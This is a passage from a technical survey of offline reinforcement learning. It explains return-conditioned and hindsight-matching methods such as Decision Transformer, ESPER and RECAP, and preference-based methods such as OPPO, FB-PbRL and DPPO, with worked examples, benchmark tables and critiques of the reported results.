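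In goal relabelling, a robot that tries to put a pot on the table but leaves it on the floor has produced a good example of putting a pot on the floor. The Categorical version uses a histogram of rewards, which keeps information that the return loses. Rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have the same undiscounted return as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 but a different histogram, so this version can aim for steady progress rather than a single burst. It sometimes matched two-peaked targets that the researchers had made up. The Bi-directional version uses a second transformer to compress the rest of a recording into a vector, so a single demonstration can serve as the request. Preferences can also help to shape such a vector, which removes the need for rewards.

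### From matching outcomes to predicting actions

The formula requires running the policy to see what it achieves, which offline training doesn't allow. But if $z$ is set to $I(\tau)$ for a recorded trajectory $\tau$, the difference $D$ is zero. As Furuta and colleagues point out, the recorded actions are then correct answers to that request. Training becomes supervised prediction of the recorded actions, by maximising

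$$\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}}\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \,\big|\, s_t,\, I(\tau_t)\big),$$

where $\tau_t$ is the rest of the trajectory from step $t$. This loss contains no Bellman target and no maximum over actions, so the runaway loop can't start.

Kang and colleagues include a second term in the offline objective that penalises differences between the generated trajectory and the recorded one. The first term alone would not penalise a trajectory that reached the requested return through OOD actions. In practice the second term is enough, since a trajectory that matches the recorded one also has the same return.

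*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer to predict the next action from recent states, actions and remaining returns. If the user asks for a return of 10 and the first step earns 3, the request for the next step becomes 7. The method matched or outperformed leading offline RL methods on Atari games, simulated running and a key-and-door task. *RvS* (2021) put goal-conditioned and reward-conditioned policies in one framework and got competitive results with a much simpler network. Its reward-conditioned policies used the average reward over the remaining steps instead of the return.

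With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the trained policy has an exact form. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For a requested return $g$,

$$\pi(a|s,g) = \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g|s,a)}{P_\beta(g|s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $P_\beta$ gives the probabilities of returns in its data. In the soup example, where the cooks use the ladle 10% of the time and only the ladle earns 10, a request for 10 gives the ladle a probability of $0.1 \times 1/0.1 = 1$. Lifting the pot by its lid has $\beta = 0$, so its probability is 0 for any return the data contain. Hindsight matching therefore has a support constraint built in, and it can still depart completely from the cooks' usual habit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*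 (2025) uses the same formula with a list of returns, so a user can set targets for several objectives at once.

A real network only approximates this. When actions are motor commands, Decision Transformer usually uses a squared-error loss. Like TD3+BC, it can therefore average a left turn and a right turn that earn the same return, and steer straight into the tree.

### Asking for more than the data contain

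People usually want a policy that does better than the data, so they ask for a high return. If the best recorded return is 10 and the request is 12, the formula gives 0/0. The network still produces an action, but no recorded example constrains it. An OOD request can therefore lead to OOD actions, even if the policy's actions were safe for every familiar request.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested how much this matters in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, where most runs have low returns, the simple RvS network improved as the requested return rose, up to a point, then got much worse. It was more robust on the medium and medium-expert data. Decision Transformer was robust on all three datasets.

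Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was ignoring implausible requested returns, which it could do because it receives the return and the state as separate inputs. When they joined the two into one input so that the model couldn't ignore the return, its performance fell at high requested returns too. The original model's reliability evidently comes from sometimes ignoring the requested return.

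Their remedy trains on high-return runs more often and teaches the policy how to act when the requested return is higher than any in the dataset. To do the latter, it takes runs from roughly the top 5%, raises their return labels to at least the highest return in the dataset, and penalises any change in the predicted actions. A request for 12 should then produce behaviour like that in the runs that earned 9 or 10. Across D4RL's running tasks, the full method improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8%, without tuning the requested return in the simulator. This makes excessive requests safer, but the policy still doesn't learn how to earn 12.

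### When luck looks like skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a failure that better data coverage can't fix. In its example, the behaviour policy chooses equally often among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and an average of −6 otherwise, so it averages −2.5 overall. The other gamble never gives exactly 1.

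Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. The safe action appears with this return in $1/3$ of all runs and the first gamble in $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. The policy therefore chooses the safe action two thirds of the time and gambles one third of the time, for an average of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

The policy loses money even though the user asked for a return of 1 and the safe action guarantees it. Selecting the runs that paid 1 removes every run in which the gamble lost, so the gamble always wins in the data the policy learns from. More data would not fix this, because it would only make the calculation more exact.

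Conditioning on return can fail even when outcomes are only slightly random. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action earns a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad action earns 1 with probability 0.01, but the behaviour policy chooses the bad action 99% of the time. A return of 1 in the data is equally likely to have come from either action, because $0.01\times0.99 = 0.99\times0.01$. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the good action would average 0.99. Conditioning on 0, the only other return in the data, gives a worse average.

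They prove a guarantee under three conditions. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of recorded runs from each starting state must earn the requested return; each step must follow fixed rules except with probability at most $\epsilon$; and the request must fall by each reward as it arrives. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H$ steps, the policy then falls short of the request by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

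For $H=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the bound is 1.2 when $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000. When $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand, the bound is 120, which is useless for a task whose maximum return is 100 because no policy could fall that far short. If the task has no randomness after the start, the bound is zero, and asking for the best possible return gives an optimal policy, provided some recorded runs achieved that return.

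Paster and colleagues prove which requested outcomes a policy can reliably achieve in a random task, if it is trained on unlimited data and remembers the whole run. Knowing that a run achieved the outcome must not change the probabilities of what the environment does next. Then the policy's actions and the environment's responses have the same probabilities as in the recorded runs that achieved the outcome, so the policy produces the same distribution of runs, all of which achieve it. The outcome "took the safe action" meets this condition, but "earned 1" doesn't, because it reveals that any gamble in the run paid off.

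ESPER groups runs with similar behaviour into clusters and replaces each run's return with its cluster's average. It chooses clusters that help one network predict the actions but don't help another predict how the environment will respond. In the example, the first gamble is labelled −2.5 even when it wins, so asking for a return of 1 produces only the safe action.

The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to defend the right-hand column, and half the recorded games came from a player who relied on this. The other game was a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random.

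| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On 2048, using all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't help the return-conditioned policy. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its clustering is sensitive to its settings. On nine of D4RL's locomotion datasets, where the simulator is close to deterministic, the three methods averaged 62.7, 63.8 and 64.2. Good scores on these datasets are weak evidence of how return conditioning would perform when the same action can lead to different outcomes.

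### Why stitching is difficult

Return conditioning also struggles to combine parts of different runs. Suppose that reaching C gives a reward of 1. Half the recorded runs from A go to B, but none of them continue to C. Runs from a second starting point go through B to C. Q-learning would learn to go from A through B to C, because the value of B doesn't depend on where a run began.

Every recorded run from A earned 0, so asking a return-conditioned policy at A for a return of 1 is out of distribution. Asking for 0 takes the policy to B half the time, but it has earned nothing by then, so the requested return is still 0 and the policy turns away from C. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a task of this form to show that the failure persists with unlimited data. A policy conditioned on its history can do even worse, because no run in the data came from A and went on to C.

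They tested this with a simulated point that had to move around a wall to a goal. When the most common behaviour at the start already led towards the useful runs, RvS did almost as well as methods that learn values, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added runs that went the other way, RvS failed too, because its earlier success had come from imitating the most common behaviour.

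Even without randomness, hindsight matching may need an enormous dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with four states in which the policy favors the better first action only if the user asks for a very high return. The probability of recording such a return is at most $10^{-H/2}$, or one in ten billion for 20 steps. Q-learning, by contrast, needs only records of the individual steps.

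On most of the D4RL datasets tested, IQL and TD3+BC outperformed return conditioning, most clearly in the mazes. The exception was a robot hand with only 25 human demonstrations, where TD3+BC was unstable and Decision Transformer outperformed IQL. With 5,000 expert demonstrations, the value-based methods recovered. Return conditioning seems most useful when the recorded behaviour is already good but there is too little of it to estimate values reliably.

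(A simpler alternative is to clone only the runs with the highest returns. Its guarantee has almost the same form. Return conditioning can also learn from the worse runs, but only if they contain something useful about how to act.)

Later methods change the requested return during the run. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, request at every step the highest return that any recorded run achieved from the current state at that step. On the map, the request at B becomes 1, so the policy goes on to C. At A the request is still 0, and the policy reaches B only half the time. They prove that an extended version, which looks more steps ahead, can find the best policy within the data. This answers the theoretical objection to stitching. Earlier remedies often departed further from hindsight matching. QDT, for example, relabels the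 returns with a learned Q-function, which brings back the estimates that hindsight matching was meant to avoid.

Asking for the highest recorded return can make the luck problem worse. Suppose a safe action always returns 0.99, while a risky one returns 1 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. The highest recorded return is 1, so following the rule literally means always choosing the risky action, which gives an average return of 0.01. Liu and colleagues also propose estimating the maximum with an expectile, as IQL does, which can reduce the influence of a rare high return.

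### Labelling steps by their advantage

Another remedy is to label individual steps instead of whole runs. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it turns out than the average result from the same state. The cooks average 1, so using the ladle has an advantage of 9 and pouring has an advantage of −1. A good step in a bad run can then get a good label, which helps with stitching. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", the requested label, "positive", also appears in the training data.

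Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, used this approach at the company Physical Intelligence to train a robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their method, RECAP, adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input during training, depending on whether the estimated advantage exceeds a threshold. The deployed robot always receives the positive label. In theory, a policy conditioned on the positive label does at least as well as the behaviour policy if the advantages are correct.

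RECAP needs value estimates only for how the recorded behaviour turned out. A second network learns to predict the actual return of each recorded run from each moment, so its training targets don't depend on other estimates or unrecorded actions. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a bootstrapped Q-function could be better in principle, but they found the simpler estimate highly reliable.

They also chose not to use a common technique that strengthens the label's effect by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without the label. Strong amplification can push movements to the extremes of the recorded range and make the robot move aggressively. Raising the threshold for a positive label was an easier way to get good results.

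The main comparison on identical data used a task of folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP completed more folds per hour than a method that weights recorded actions by their advantage, much as IQL's policy step does. The weighted method had a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting nearly discards the poor actions, whereas conditioning keeps them as labelled examples. A standard policy-gradient method also did worse than RECAP on these data.

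The larger gains came with new experience. After demonstrations, the robots attempted each task, people marked the attempts as successes or failures and sometimes took over to correct mistakes, and the model trained again on everything collected. After this practice, the model more than doubled its successes per hour at folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. In a separate test, two rounds of 600 attempts each raised the success rate to 97% on a shirt position that the earlier policy often got wrong. *ExToken* (2026) classes RECAP as offline RL, which is accurate for each round of training but not for the whole process, because the robots collect new data between rounds.

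Collecting new data also reduces the effect of luck. Advantage labels don't remove it entirely, because a lucky result soon after an action still counts in the action's favour. In the example where the bad action was 99 times as common as the good one, every win would get a positive label, so the first trained policy would still choose each action half the time. But if that policy collected the next dataset, 99% of the wins would come from the good action, and the second policy would choose it 99% of the time. This second round isn't possible when training is limited to the original records.

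## Using preferences to choose which hindsight target to imitate

Return conditioning needs rewards, and the Bi-directional Decision Transformer needs a demonstration to copy. Kang and colleagues designed a hindsight-matching method, offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), that needs only preference comparisons. OPPO learns to summarize each recorded run and uses the comparisons to infer the summary of an ideal run. After training, the policy always receives that summary as its target.

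### How OPPO works

OPPO trains two networks and one vector. The *encoder* $I_\theta$ turns a recorded trajectory into a context $z$, a list of 16 numbers (8 for HalfCheetah). The *context policy* $\pi(a|s,z)$ predicts the next action from recent steps and the context. The vector $z^*$ has the same length as a context and represents a hypothetical trajectory that people would prefer to every trajectory in the dataset.

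The *hindsight loss* trains the encoder and the policy together. The encoder compresses a run into a context, and the policy has to reproduce the run's actions from that context, with a squared-error penalty for mistakes. If the context records which way a driver steered around the tree, the policy can reproduce either turn without averaging the two. This loss needs no labels, so it can use the whole dataset.

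The preference labels come in through a *triplet loss*,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\|z^*-z^+\| - \|z^*-z^-\| + m,\; 0\big)\big],$$

where $z^+$ is the context of the preferred run, $z^-$ is the context of the other run, and the margin $m$ is 1 in the D4RL experiments. If $z^*$ is 3 units from the preferred run and 3.5 from the other, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the preferred run is closer by at least the margin. Kang and colleagues assume that people judge in much the same way: they compare each run with an ideal one and prefer the closer match.

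Training alternates between recorded runs and labelled pairs. OPPO first updates the encoder and the policy on a batch of recorded runs, using the hindsight loss, a smaller amount of the triplet loss, and a penalty that limits the size of the contexts. It then updates the encoder and $z^*$ on a batch of labelled pairs, using the triplet loss alone.

In the soup example, the encoder might place pouring runs near 0 and ladle runs near 1. The hindsight loss trains the policy to imitate both, which keeps its actions close to the data. The preferences then move $z^*$ towards 1, so the policy uses the ladle. No recorded run includes lifting the pot by its lid, so no context seen in training should produce that action. Unlike Decision Transformer, OPPO also doesn't need anyone to choose a target return.

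### How far the chosen context can drift

The catch is the word "familiar". Suppose there is one label, with $z^+ = 1$ for the ladle run and $z^- = 0$ for the pouring run, and the margin is below 1. Between 0 and 1, the triplet loss is $1 + m - 2z^*$, or zero if that is negative. It therefore vanishes at

$$z^* = \frac{1+m}{2}.$$

When $z^*$ is above 1, the difference between the two distances is always $-1$, so the loss stays at zero however large $z^*$ becomes. With $m = 0.5$, the loss is zero for every value above 0.75, including 1,000. The policy has trained only on contexts near 0 and 1, so a context of 1,000 is OOD, like asking a return-conditioned policy for a higher return than any run achieved.

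With a single label, training that starts from below would stop near 0.75, so only a bad starting point or a large step would send $z^*$ far away. Two labels can be enough to push it outwards. Suppose each context consists of two numbers, the preferred runs are at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the runs they beat are at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. With $m = 1$, the average loss is 0.59 at $z^* = (1,0)$, 0.07 at $(3,0)$ and 0.006 at $(10,0)$. The loss never reaches zero, so moving $z^*$ further from the data in this direction always lowers it.

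OPPO has some protection against this because its encoder can move preferred runs away from the others, which lets the loss reach zero closer to the data. But the preferences alone can't keep $z^*$ in range. The size penalty applies only to the encoder's contexts, and $z^*$ has just a weak pull towards zero.

Kang and colleagues measured how far $z^*$ ended up from the recorded contexts. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the nearest was 12.4 units away and the farthest 16.4. These distances show that OPPO wasn't simply picking out a recorded run. They don't settle whether $z^*$ lay outside the region the recorded contexts surround, because a point in the middle of a hollow ball is also far from everything on its surface.

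They also encoded a run by an expert policy trained online. On seven of the nine datasets, the expert's context was closer to $z^*$ than most recorded contexts were. It was closer than only 7% of them on Walker2d's medium-replay data and 30% on Hopper's medium data. Yet on the Hopper dataset, OPPO scored about ten points more than Decision Transformer did with true rewards, so the distance between $z^*$ and the expert's context poorly predicts performance.

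One possible explanation is that strange contexts have little effect on the policy. Kang and colleagues built it from Decision Transformer's code, and Nguyen and colleagues had found that Decision Transformer sometimes ignores implausible target returns. A weak response to strange contexts would make a distant $z^*$ less dangerous, but it would also reduce the preferences' influence on the policy.

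### What the preferences add

The main test used D4RL's nine running datasets, with 50,000 scripted labels per dataset and three random seeds. The table gives the sum of the nine normalised scores.

| Method | Source of the goal | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| OPPO | Comparisons | 717.7 |
| Decision Transformer | True rewards | 714.5 |
| IQL | True rewards | 692.4 |
| Decision Transformer | Reward learned from comparisons | 683.0 |
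| Behavioural cloning | None | 429.2 |

OPPO did as well as Decision Transformer with true rewards, which is a good result for a method trained without rewards. Its lead over Decision Transformer with learned rewards is less convincing because it comes entirely from the three Hopper datasets. OPPO was 42 points ahead on those and 7 points behind on the other six. On two of the Hopper datasets, the learned-reward version's standard deviation was more than 20 points.

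That version was also at a disadvantage because Kang and colleagues trained it on learned returns but ran it with the target returns from the original Decision Transformer work, which are in units of true reward. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of a learned reward, so the same target could be typical of the returns one policy was trained on but far outside the range for another. A target taken from the learned returns would have made the test fairer.

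The best evidence that the preferences matter comes from running the same policy with different contexts. The policy scored 717.7 in total with $z^*$, 581.9 with the context of the highest-return recorded run, and 448.9 with that of the lowest-return run. The effect was largest where the recorded runs differed most. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the three scores were 71.7, 55.7 and 6.8. On HalfCheetah's medium data, they were nearly the same, at 43.4, 42.5 and 42.4.

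Giving the policy a run's context doesn't guarantee that it can reproduce the run, so the comparison doesn't quite support Kang and colleagues' conclusion that $z^*$ produces behaviour better than any recorded run. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, half of which is expert behaviour, the policy scored only 48.3 when given the best run's context. Perhaps $z^*$ gives the policy a clearer instruction than the context of a single run, which also encodes that run's chance events.

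An ablation tested whether the preferences need to shape the encoder as well as choose $z^*$. When the triplet loss updated only $z^*$, the total score on the three medium-replay datasets fell from 200.4 to 184.2. Over all nine datasets it fell from 717.7 to 679.8, with most of the drop again on Hopper. Plots of the contexts lost almost all visible structure, but the search still found a useful $z^*$, so the hindsight loss evidently produces a fairly good set of behaviours by itself.

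OPPO also worked with fewer labels, although Kang and colleagues tested this only on Hopper. OPPO's total score over the three Hopper datasets was 283.1 with 50,000 labels, 254.2 with 1,000 and 250.9 with 500. Most of the drop was on the medium-replay data, where the score fell from 88.9 with 50,000 labels to 68.5 with 500. On the medium-expert data it fell by only three points.

With Kim and colleagues' human labels, OPPO averaged 95.6 on four running datasets and 88.8 on four robot-arm datasets. IQL with Preference Transformer's rewards averaged 83.7 and 74.7, and STAR and IQL with true rewards also averaged less than OPPO on both groups. But OPPO's averages again come from three seeds, and one Hopper dataset accounts for 39 of the 47 points by which its total on the running datasets exceeds Preference Transformer's. Preference Transformer's standard deviation on that dataset was 34. The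 robot-arm results are more encouraging, especially for picking up a can after training on demonstrations from several people, where OPPO scored 86.7 and Preference Transformer 50.5.

None of these tests used the mazes. OPPO summarises runs and imitates them, so it probably struggles with stitching, as other hindsight-matching methods do.

### Is a reward an information bottleneck?

Kang and colleagues give a more general reason to avoid learning a reward. They argue that reducing people's preferences to one number per step creates an *information bottleneck*, which a context with many dimensions avoids. The argument is strongest where history matters. For example, adding salt to soup is a mistake if the soup has already been salted, and a context could distinguish one salting from two because it summarises the whole run. Kang and colleagues also cite the risk of over-optimising a learned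 reward.

Comparing how many numbers each method uses doesn't support the argument that rewards are a bottleneck, though. A reward function gives a number for every state and action, and a large network can represent a very complicated one. OPPO represents the entire goal with the 16 numbers of $z^*$ and what the encoder has learned from the labels. If there is a bottleneck, it comes from assuming that rewards ignore history and can be added up, and Preference Transformer had already relaxed that assumption while still using rewards.

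The D4RL results can't test the claim either. Running tasks are scored by adding up a reward for each step, so a per-step reward loses no information about the goal. Decision Transformer learned the goal entirely from such rewards and got within 3.2 points of OPPO's total. A proper test would need a task in which history matters and a reward-based method with the same policy network to compare against. The experiments do support the view that a policy can learn about as well through a context learned from comparisons as through true returns.

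### A context that stands for a reward

In their paper on reward-free representations, Yang and colleagues kept the search for $z^*$ but used contexts to represent tasks. The policy in their method, FB-PbRL, is trained to do the given task as well as possible instead of imitating a run.

The method relies on the *successor measure*, which is the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state after taking an action. Once these visits are known, the policy's Q-value for a new reward can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a robot puts a pot of soup on the hob. Under its current policy, the discounted visits total ten, with six to states where the soup is simmering and four to states where it is boiling over. If simmering earns 1 and boiling over earns $-1$, the Q-value is $6 - 4 = 2$. If simmering instead earns 0 and boiling over earns 1, the Q-value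 is 4.

Storing the visits for every policy would be impossible, so FB-PbRL approximates them with two networks. The *forward* network produces a vector $F(s,a,z)$, the *backward* network produces a vector $B(s')$, and their dot product estimates how often the policy for task $z$ will visit $s'$. For a known reward $r$, the task vector is the average of $B(s)\,r(s)$ over the data, and the Q-value becomes

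$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

The policy for $z$ chooses the action that maximises this value. Pretraining uses many random values of $z$ and no labels, so one pretrained model can be used for every task with the same simulated body.

To choose $z^*$ from comparisons, Yang and colleagues summarise each labelled segment by averaging $B$ over its steps. They then minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z^*,z^+)}}{e^{\cos(z^*,z^+)}+e^{\cos(z^*,z^-)}},$$

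where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosines of 0.6 and 0.1 give the preferred segment a probability of 0.62. Only the direction of $z^*$ matters, and the algorithm resets its length after every update. It therefore can't run off to infinity as it can under OPPO's triplet loss, though it can still point in an unfamiliar direction.

This is a form of the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B(s)$, a segment's average reward is the dot product of those weights with the segment's summary. Pretraining encourages the components of $B$ to be uncorrelated and equally scaled, and when they are, the weights equal $z^*$. By Yang and colleagues' own derivation, $z^*$ is a linear reward function with 50 or 100 coefficients, although they say their method avoids learning a reward model. The method only avoids having to train a large reward network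 from scratch on the labels.

### Bringing the context back into range

When the networks were frozen, the search often ended with $z^*$ far from the summaries of the labelled segments. Pretraining had used generic task vectors, so nothing in it made the networks especially accurate around the task that people wanted.

FB-PbRL therefore fine-tunes $F$, $B$, $z^*$ and the policy together. Each step updates $F$ and $B$ to predict visits under the current $z^*$, uses the preference loss to update $B$ and $z^*$, and trains the policy for that $z^*$. In a two-dimensional plot for a Walker task, $z^*$ lay among the high-return segments after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues describe this as bringing the context into distribution.

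The plot is limited evidence because fine-tuning changes the summaries of the recorded segments as well as $z^*$, so the two can move closer together without the policy's actions getting any closer to the recorded ones. Yang and colleagues also tried directly penalizing the distance between $z^*$ and the average preferred segment. This didn't improve performance, which they attribute to fine-tuning already having the same effect.

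*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the search differently. Its method starts from the $z$ whose implied rewards best fit a known reward function, then adjusts $z$ to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states, with a penalty for changing the implied rewards too much across the dataset. This improved performance on 18 of 20 control tasks without changing the networks. Penalizing changes in the rewards seems more sensible than penalizing changes in $z$ itself, since a large change in $z$ may hardly alter the task. However, the method needs known rewards to find its starting point, and comparisons alone don't provide them.

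### A harder test for both methods

Yang and colleagues mostly avoided D4RL because policies trained on poor rewards can still do well there. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), for example, reward models of markedly different accuracy led to similar policies on 12 D4RL tasks.

They instead used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and simple navigation problems. The data came from a task-independent exploration algorithm that sought out unfamiliar states, with five million steps for each body. Each task had 2,000 scripted comparisons of 200-step segments. The highest possible return is 1,000.

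The table gives average returns over four tasks per domain, calculated from the individual task scores. Two of the printed Cheetah averages, 200.9 for OPPO and 344.7 for FB-PbRL without fine-tuning, don't match the task scores in their rows. OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE are two-step methods that use IQL. DPPO trains a policy on comparisons without a reward model.

| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Quadruped | PointMass |
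|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 202 | 242 | 309 | 16 |
| OPPO | 251 | 247 | 569 | 24 |
| LiRE | 313 | 232 | 379 | 102 |
| CLARIFY | 272 | 249 | 603 | 318 |
| OPRL | 276 | 254 | 631 | 337 |
| FB-PbRL, search only | 424 | 533 | 663 | 69 |
| FB-PbRL, fine-tuned | 622 | 763 | 847 | 571 |

OPPO did worse than OPRL on 13 of the 16 tasks. OPRL could choose which segments to compare, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap on PointMass, where a point has to reach a goal in a four-room maze. Data collected by an exploring agent contain few complete runs to a particular room, so a method that imitates runs has few suitable examples.

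Fine-tuned FB-PbRL had the highest average in all four domains and the best score on 15 of the 16 tasks. Only part of this lead comes from how it uses preferences. Yang and colleagues also trained a version that kept the forward and backward networks but learned an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. It averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped, higher than every competing method in the table. On Cheetah and Walker, most of FB-PbRL's lead remains when a reward model replaces the contrastive search. On Quadruped, the search accounts for more of the lead.

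(The comparison with the reward model has problems of its own. That version had three million training steps in total, against four million for FB-PbRL, and it used an additional value loss. The table comparing the two also gives FB-PbRL's Walker average as 794.5, although the task scores average 762.9.)

Another ablation replaced the cosine loss with a triplet loss like OPPO's. The averages fell to 586, 716 and 754, and training was less stable. This supports using the cosine loss, but FB-PbRL with the triplet loss still did far better than OPPO. The bigger difference between the two methods is that FB-PbRL can assemble new behaviour from the explorer's records by estimating where actions lead.

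Fine-tuned FB-PbRL failed at the PointMass goal in the bottom-right room, where it averaged 6 and CLARIFY averaged 78. The recorded runs all began in the top-left room and rarely reached the opposite corner, so the data contained little information about that room, and better preferences can't supply it. Even with true rewards for 10,000 steps, the pretrained model averaged only 236 there, and its results varied widely between seeds.

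The number and accuracy of labels mattered less. In a test with shorter segments, cutting comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped average by only about 10%. With 20% of the labels corrupted, FB-PbRL still outperformed the other preference methods there.

The tests with human labels are harder to interpret. On two datasets of a robot hand turning a pen, FB-PbRL scored 70 and 89, compared with 76 and 75 for DPPO. But Yang and colleagues found that 60% and 55% of the human labels contradicted the true reward, more than the 50% expected from random labels. Good scores with such labels probably come more from the recorded behaviour than from the preferences.

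### Unrecorded actions in the value target

OPPO's hindsight loss never needs the value of an unrecorded action. FB-PbRL gives up this protection. To predict future visits, it trains on the loss

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^\dagger) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',\pi(s'),z)^\top \bar B(s^\dagger)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\big],$$

where $s^\dagger$ is a randomly chosen recorded state and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The target contains $\pi(s')$, the current policy's action in the next state, which need not be in the data. Because the policy also trains to maximise $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, the runaway loop of Q-learning can return, with predicted visits in place of predicted rewards.

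In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) removed every leftward action from a maze dataset, leaving enough information to reach two goals. The standard forward-backward method overestimated the values of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A version with a CQL-style penalty, which lowered the values of unrecorded actions for many tasks at once, reached both.

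The damage depended strongly on the data. The penalty raised the aggregate score from 99 to 148 with samples of 100,000 steps from three exploration datasets, but only from 256 to 267 with the full datasets, because a larger dataset is more likely to contain an action close to the one the policy chooses. On D4RL's narrower Walker2d and HalfCheetah data, the standard method reached only 10% of CQL's score, and the penalised version about 68%. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later thesis on these methods, likewise concludes that the added caution doesn't hurt performance on large, diverse datasets.

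FB-PbRL's main results come from large exploration datasets, where out-of-distribution actions do the least harm. Its policy loss there has no term that favours recorded actions. That may have helped it against OPRL, CLARIFY and LiRE, which all used IQL and so stayed close to the explorer's aimless behaviour. But the standard forward-backward model performed poorly on the pen data, so Yang and colleagues changed the architecture and added a behavioural-cloning term. On narrow data, the preferences and the search for $z^*$ were evidently not enough to keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

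Their theoretical guarantee bounds the loss from choosing $z^*$ with a limited number of labels, then adds a term $\epsilon_{FB}$ for the error of the pretrained policies. Any harm from unrecorded actions is part of $\epsilon_{FB}$, which the proof takes as given, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Large datasets don't remove all the errors. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, examined forward-backward models trained on the full exploration data for Walker. Many of the predicted visit counts were negative, which real counts can't be, and some were enormous. Jeen and colleagues' penalty reduced these errors, but many remained.

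Zheng and colleagues' own method, BREEZE, borrows its remedy of expectile values and weighted cloning from IQL and applies it to every task. On 100,000-step samples of data from the exploration algorithm that FB-PbRL also used, BREEZE raised the Quadruped score from 176 to 474 and the Walker score from 264 to 525. On the full datasets, the scores rose much less, from 671 to 725 for Quadruped and from 661 to 693 for Walker.

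Some of the improvement came from better networks and a more flexible generative policy. Zheng and colleagues also reported each method's best result during training, which the owner of a kitchen robot couldn't identify without trial runs. Still, the remedy doesn't depend on where $z$ comes from, so it should be possible to combine it with a $z^*$ chosen by preferences. The combined method would again have two separate safeguards to get right, one for the context and one for the actions.

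## Training the policy directly on comparisons

OPPO and FB-PbRL use comparisons to choose a context that determines how the policy acts. Other one-step methods use no context and adjust the policy's actions directly from the comparisons.

One argument for training the policy directly on comparisons is that every extra network adds errors. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that a two-step method can train up to four networks (a reward model, two critics and an actor), and that errors pass from each to the next. Deciding when to stop training the reward model also ideally requires a held-back set of labelled pairs, and a dataset with 100 labels has few to spare. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* adds that predicting which clip a person prefers is easier than recovering the rewards behind the choice, because the labels give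 the correct answers to the prediction task.

### Moving towards the preferred clip

That paper's method, DPPO, measures how far a policy is from a segment of $k$ steps by comparing actions:

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\|\tilde a - a_t\|\big].$$

In each recorded state, the policy proposes an action $\tilde a$, and the distance is the average gap between the proposals and the recorded actions. Training then maximises the score

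$$\log\frac{e^{-d^+}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-\lambda d^-}},$$

where $d^+$ is the distance to the preferred segment, $d^-$ is the distance to the other one, and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1.

The weight $\lambda$ keeps the policy near the data. With $\lambda = 1$, the score would depend only on the difference between the two distances, so a policy could move far from both segments without lowering its score. For example, distances of 1 and 2 would score −0.31, and so would distances of 11 and 12. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two scores are −0.69 and −5.01.

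This protection doesn't cover states that appear only in rejected segments. In those states, the score still rises as the policy moves away from the recorded action, in any direction. Most segments win some comparisons and lose others, which reduces the problem. If every comparison had equal influence, training at $\lambda = 0.5$ would move the policy toward a segment's actions overall once the segment won more than a third of its comparisons, instead of more than half.

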